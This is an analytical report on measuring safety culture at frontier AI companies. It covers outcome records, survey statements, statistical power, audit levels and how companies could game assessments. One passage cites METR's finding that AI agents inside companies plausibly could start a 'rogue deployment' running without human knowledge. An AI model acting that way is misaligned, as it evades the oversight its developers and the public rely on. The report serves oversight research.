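The researchers should fix the outcomes before anyone sees the scores, or they could search dozens of measures for a few that happen to fit. Major accidents are too rare to use, and counts of disclosed incidents partly reflect how hard a company looks. Everyday conduct gives more data:

| Outcome | What to record | How a company could distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Promised tests | Share of the tests promised for a release that staff finished, at the promised length, before the release | Promising fewer or shorter tests |
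| Reported faults | Days from the report of a serious fault to a confirmed fix, including faults that are still open | Downgrading a fault, or closing it without a fix |
| Objections | Share of formal safety objections that changed a decision, and what later happened to the people who made them | Settling disputes in conversations that leave no record |

A dispute over OpenAI's GPT-4o shows why the record should list tests and dates. In *GPT-4o launched with rushed safety tests, OpenAI employees say*, Ayag recounts a July 2024 Washington Post report. Three anonymous employees said the company had rushed safety tests to meet a May deadline, and one said it had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. A spokesperson replied that OpenAI "didn't cut corners". Both accounts could be honest, because a company can rush its tests and still complete them all. A list of the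 promised tests, with the planned and actual hours for each, would settle most of the dispute.

Some objections are wrong, so a company that acts on every objection is not necessarily the safest. Reviewers who don't know what the company decided could judge a sample of objections on the evidence available at the time. Researchers should then measure how often the company acted on the objections the reviewers thought sound. Kroll and colleagues argue that permission to raise a concern is not enough unless the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat that concern as decisive. Researchers should therefore also record whether the company had written down in advance which test results would stop a release.

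Someone who does not rate the culture must record each outcome. A rater who admires a company may count a nearly finished test as finished, accept a manager's word that a fault is fixed, or see a rejected objection as a reasonable disagreement. If raters' general opinion of a company accounts for 30% of the variation in both culture scores and outcome scores, and nothing else connects the two, the scores will still have a correlation of 0.3, about what a modestly useful predictor would produce.

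### Grading qualifications and powers

Doctorates are too common among AI researchers to distinguish one company from another, so the study should use credentials that vary between companies. It should cover the people who plan tests, run security and approve releases, and grade three things.

Relevant safety training could include assessed courses in subjects such as hazard analysis, and years spent managing safety in a dangerous industry.

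A company could measure tested competence by having candidates review a fictional release file with planted mistakes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes errors that would make good questions. For example, a file might report excellent results for the public product but leave out an internal tool with wider permissions. Another might report sound tests that were run before somebody loosened the model's filters. Markers who don't know where the candidates work can count the mistakes each one finds. They should find it easier to agree on these answers than on how dangerous advanced AI is.

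Formal authority depends on whether a named, qualified person can stop a release without an executive's consent. A simple scale would be:

- **0:** Nobody has a defined safety role in the release.
- **1:** A named, qualified person can advise against it.
- **2:** That person can stop it, but an executive can overturn the decision.
- **3:** That person can stop it, and only a body independent of the project and its executives can overturn the decision.

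A committee's power is hard to place on this scale. Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren* reports that OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee an independent board committee that can delay releases until they meet safety criteria. No individual expert holds this power, so the researchers should record it separately, along with how often the committee has used it.

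### Three scores for culture

Public statements, staff answers and observed decisions need separate scores, because a company can do well on one and badly on another.

Outside raters can score statements from published documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave xAI 75% for a culture of speaking up, because xAI promises anonymous reporting and whistleblower protection in its framework. It gave 50% for risk culture and praised the framework's mention of employee surveys. But the survey in the quoted passage asks staff to forecast advances in AI, such as benchmark results. It does not ask whether their managers skip tests. These scores may be fair for a document, but they are weak evidence of what working at xAI is like.

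OpenAI would also score well on its statements. In January, it published a policy that protects employees' rights to raise issues, including about AI safety (OpenAI, 2026). But the policy can't show how safe staff feel using it. Confidential surveys before and after the company dismissed three safety researchers that autumn could have shown whether their colleagues became more afraid to raise issues.

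Researchers could start from existing questionnaires on psychological safety, or how comfortable people feel taking risks in front of colleagues. *Safety First* (2026) used 11 statements, including "I feel safe offering new ideas, even if they aren't fully-formed ideas." But someone may happily suggest a half-formed idea and still be afraid to ask for a launch delay. The survey therefore needs statements about AI work. Like the more useful statements in the nuclear questionnaire, they should describe what happens at work and not what people believe they ought to do:

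| Draft statement | What it would detect |
|---|---|
| In the past six months, my team released something before finishing a planned safety test. | Skipped tests that are missing from the official record |
| When a safety test runs late, my manager is willing to move the launch date. | Whether safety or the schedule wins under pressure |
| Reporting a serious fault just before a launch would damage my career here. | Fear of retaliation |
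| I can name the person who has the power to stop the release I am working on. | Formal authority that exists only on paper |
| Someone here has told me to withhold information that an outside tester asked for. | Selective access |

The statement about skipped tests overlaps with one of the outcomes, how many promised tests get finished. The researchers should leave it out of the culture score when they predict that outcome, and use it to check the company's records instead.

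To measure observed decisions, raters could judge what managers did in a random sample of past cases where safety and the schedule conflicted. The decisions should all date from before the outcome year, and people other than the raters should record the outcomes.

### What existing surveys cover

AIWI, a non-profit that works on protections for AI employees, developed an anonymous survey with Coventry University and has invited staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to take it. The questions, all optional, cover barriers to speaking up and how companies evaluate concerns. Respondents don't have to name their employer. To screen out impostors, AIWI includes details that only an insider should know.

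AIWI does not compare or rank companies, so outsiders can't use its survey to tell which one has the better safety climate. Its respondents are also volunteers, who may be unusually worried or loyal. AIWI promises to collect no metadata but also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, which might put off a nervous employee.

Other assessments mostly rely on companies' own answers or documents. Future of Life Institute (2025) sent companies a questionnaire about their whistleblowing policies. AIWI separately rates how openly companies publish such policies and their results, and says that it does not evaluate culture or past retaliation. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, outside assessments of AI companies focused comparatively little on safety culture.

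The nuclear industry offers a more thorough model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes how the IAEA visits facilities, reviews documents and procedures, and interviews staff. The agency examines staff attitudes and understanding of risks, and how the organisation communicates and allocates resources.

### Nine companies are too few

Suppose that researchers collected all these scores for the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index. To reach the usual 5% significance level, a correlation would have to exceed

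t / √(t² + n − 2)

where n is the number of companies and t is the critical value of the t distribution, about 2.36 for nine companies. The threshold is about 0.67. If the true correlation were 0.3, the study would detect it only about 12% of the time. Even a successful study would mislead, because it would report a correlation more than twice the true one.

The number of organisations needed for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of r is roughly

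3 + ((1.96 + 0.84) / artanh(r))²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting the correlation. The function artanh, the inverse hyperbolic tangent, stretches the scale so that the sampling error hardly depends on the size of the correlation. For r = 0.3, the study needs about 85 organisations.

That would be enough to show that one predictor works, but not to show which of the two works better. If the true correlations for the two predictors were 0.3 and 0.1, and the predictors were unrelated, researchers would need about 360 organisations for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which is far more than the number of frontier AI companies.

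Comparing teams or projects within companies is a partial remedy. Nine companies with 20 teams each would provide 180 teams. But teams in one company share executives, security systems and commercial pressures, so they are not independent. They are worth roughly

N / (1 + (m − 1)ab)

independent teams, where N is the total number of teams and m is the number in each company. The letters a and b stand for the shares of the variation in the predictor and in the outcome that lie between companies. If both shares are 20%, the 180 teams are worth about 102. If both are 40%, they are worth about 45. If teams in the same company do not differ at all, they are worth nine.

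Comparing teams within a company cannot show whether published pledges predict safe practice, because every team has the same pledges. The same is true of formal authority if one person approves every release. Training, competence and survey scores are more likely to vary between teams. A manager could use the results to decide which team to worry about, but an insurer choosing between companies would have to assume that what predicts safe practice among teams also predicts it among companies.

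### What auditors could see

A study like this would need the kind of access that auditors have. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, with rough estimates of the cost:

| Level | Duration | Evidence about the organisation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Company's written statements, organisation chart, interviews with key staff | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Months | Decision records, logs of escalated concerns, past incidents, interviews across departments | $1 million or more |
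| 3 | Several years | Any process or decision, internal messages about safety, an assessment of safety culture | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Several independent audit teams, unannounced inspections, interviews at short notice | Several million dollars a year |

Level 2 audits would provide most of the records for the three outcomes. Nine such audits would cost at least $9 million, and 85 at least $85 million. But auditors at this level assume that the areas they sample are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them. Only level 3 includes a full assessment of safety culture, and in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues considered that level very difficult to achieve.

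The proposal is to assess culture once or twice a year, because it changes slowly. This seems reasonable in normal times, but not after a wave of dismissals or a serious incident. The proposal already includes extra reviews after incidents, and a short staff survey could be part of them.

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models and some non-public information, including how the companies used those models. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. The report covered models and monitoring rather than culture, but it shows that four competitors were willing to give the same assessor access.

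Independence is harder to arrange. Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors to hold no direct stake in the company, and they recommend finding ways to end auditors' financial dependence on the companies they audit. They note that people in other fields often see a threat to independence when one client supplies 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees. A firm whose only clients were the nine companies in the index, all paying equal fees, would still get 11% of its fees from each.

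METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research* page, but it depends on companies for access and model use, which they could withdraw. Mikita Balesni, one of the dismissed OpenAI researchers, feared that the company would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, in a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Contracts that guarantee access for several years, and require a public explanation if the company ends it early, would protect assessors better than the company's goodwill.

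### Can an audit measure culture?

Six months after the audit proposal, Kroll and colleagues warned that a safety culture is "not an instrument to be deployed". They repeat a complaint by the sociologist Susan Silbey that engineers treat culture like an operating system they can install. In their view, culture affects which safety actions people regard as legitimate, but it does not ensure that those actions happen. For example, a culture may let a junior pilot overrule a senior one for safety, but the decision stands only if the organisation has accepted a short-term loss to avoid a larger catastrophe.

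This warning is about installing a culture, so it does not rule out measuring one. Brundage and colleagues also use culture partly as a clue to where safeguards may be missing. If staff describe cutting corners in one area, auditors should look harder there.

The warning matters more once a good culture score brings a reward, because a company could then appoint an official critic just to earn the mark. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which people assigned to play devil's advocate had limited effect when their dissent was not authentic or colleagues saw it as a formality. They argue that a critic needs independence, information, protection from retaliation and influence over decisions. An auditor can check each of these, and get much better evidence than a job title provides, by finding out who sets the critic's pay, which files the critic can open, what happened to earlier critics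 and which decisions changed.

### Fear, gaming and selective access

Fear of retaliation can make a workplace look better in a survey than it is, because frightened staff may not reply. If 40% of staff fear retaliation and 30% of them reply, compared with 60% of their colleagues, only 25% of the replies will come from frightened staff. AIWI has documented six named insiders who raised concerns about AI companies and 16 anonymous cases, so anonymity probably matters a lot to respondents.

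Demographic answers can identify people even in a survey that leaves out names. *When technology is not enough* (2025), a pilot study of security culture at an industrial company, ran an anonymous, voluntary survey and reported only combined results, but it asked 12 demographic questions. Four questions with five possible answers each give 625 combinations, enough to identify many people in a department of 200. An AI survey should ask only for team and broad role, and researchers should publish no result for a group with fewer than ten replies. That minimum would exclude many small teams from the comparison within companies.

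For the most sensitive questions, such as whether someone has seen a skipped test, researchers can protect respondents with a coin toss. Each person tosses a coin in private, answers "yes" if it lands heads and tells the truth if it lands tails. A "yes" may only reflect the coin, so it doesn't prove that the person saw a skipped test. If y is the share who answer "yes", the true share is about 2y − 1, so 60% would imply that 20% had seen one. In this example, researchers would need about six times as many replies to get the same precision as asking directly.

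Managers may also coach their staff on how to answer the survey. If coaching adds as much variation to the scores as real differences in climate do, and is unrelated to those differences, a correlation of 0.3 falls to 0.3/√2, or about 0.21. If the worst managers coach hardest, the scores could rank teams in the wrong order. Employees who own shares in their company have a financial reason to protect its reputation. An outside body should therefore run the survey, change some of the questions each time and compare the answers with test records.

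The researchers could reduce the incentive to cheat by publishing the correlations without any company's score, much as AIWI declines to rank employers. But the incentive would return if an insurer later used the survey to set premiums. Even if the survey had predicted safe practice before then, it might stop doing so, and researchers would have to test it again.

Selective access is easier to counter. Auditors should choose interviewees at random from the full staff list and decisions at random from the complete log. If staff bypassed the release rules in 10% of decisions, a random sample of 30 would include at least one bypass about 96% of the time, but a sample chosen by the company might include none. Brundage and colleagues also recommend protected channels for whistleblowers and comparisons of public documents with private ones. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they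 recommend that auditors infer that the withheld information is unfavorable, as financial auditors can.
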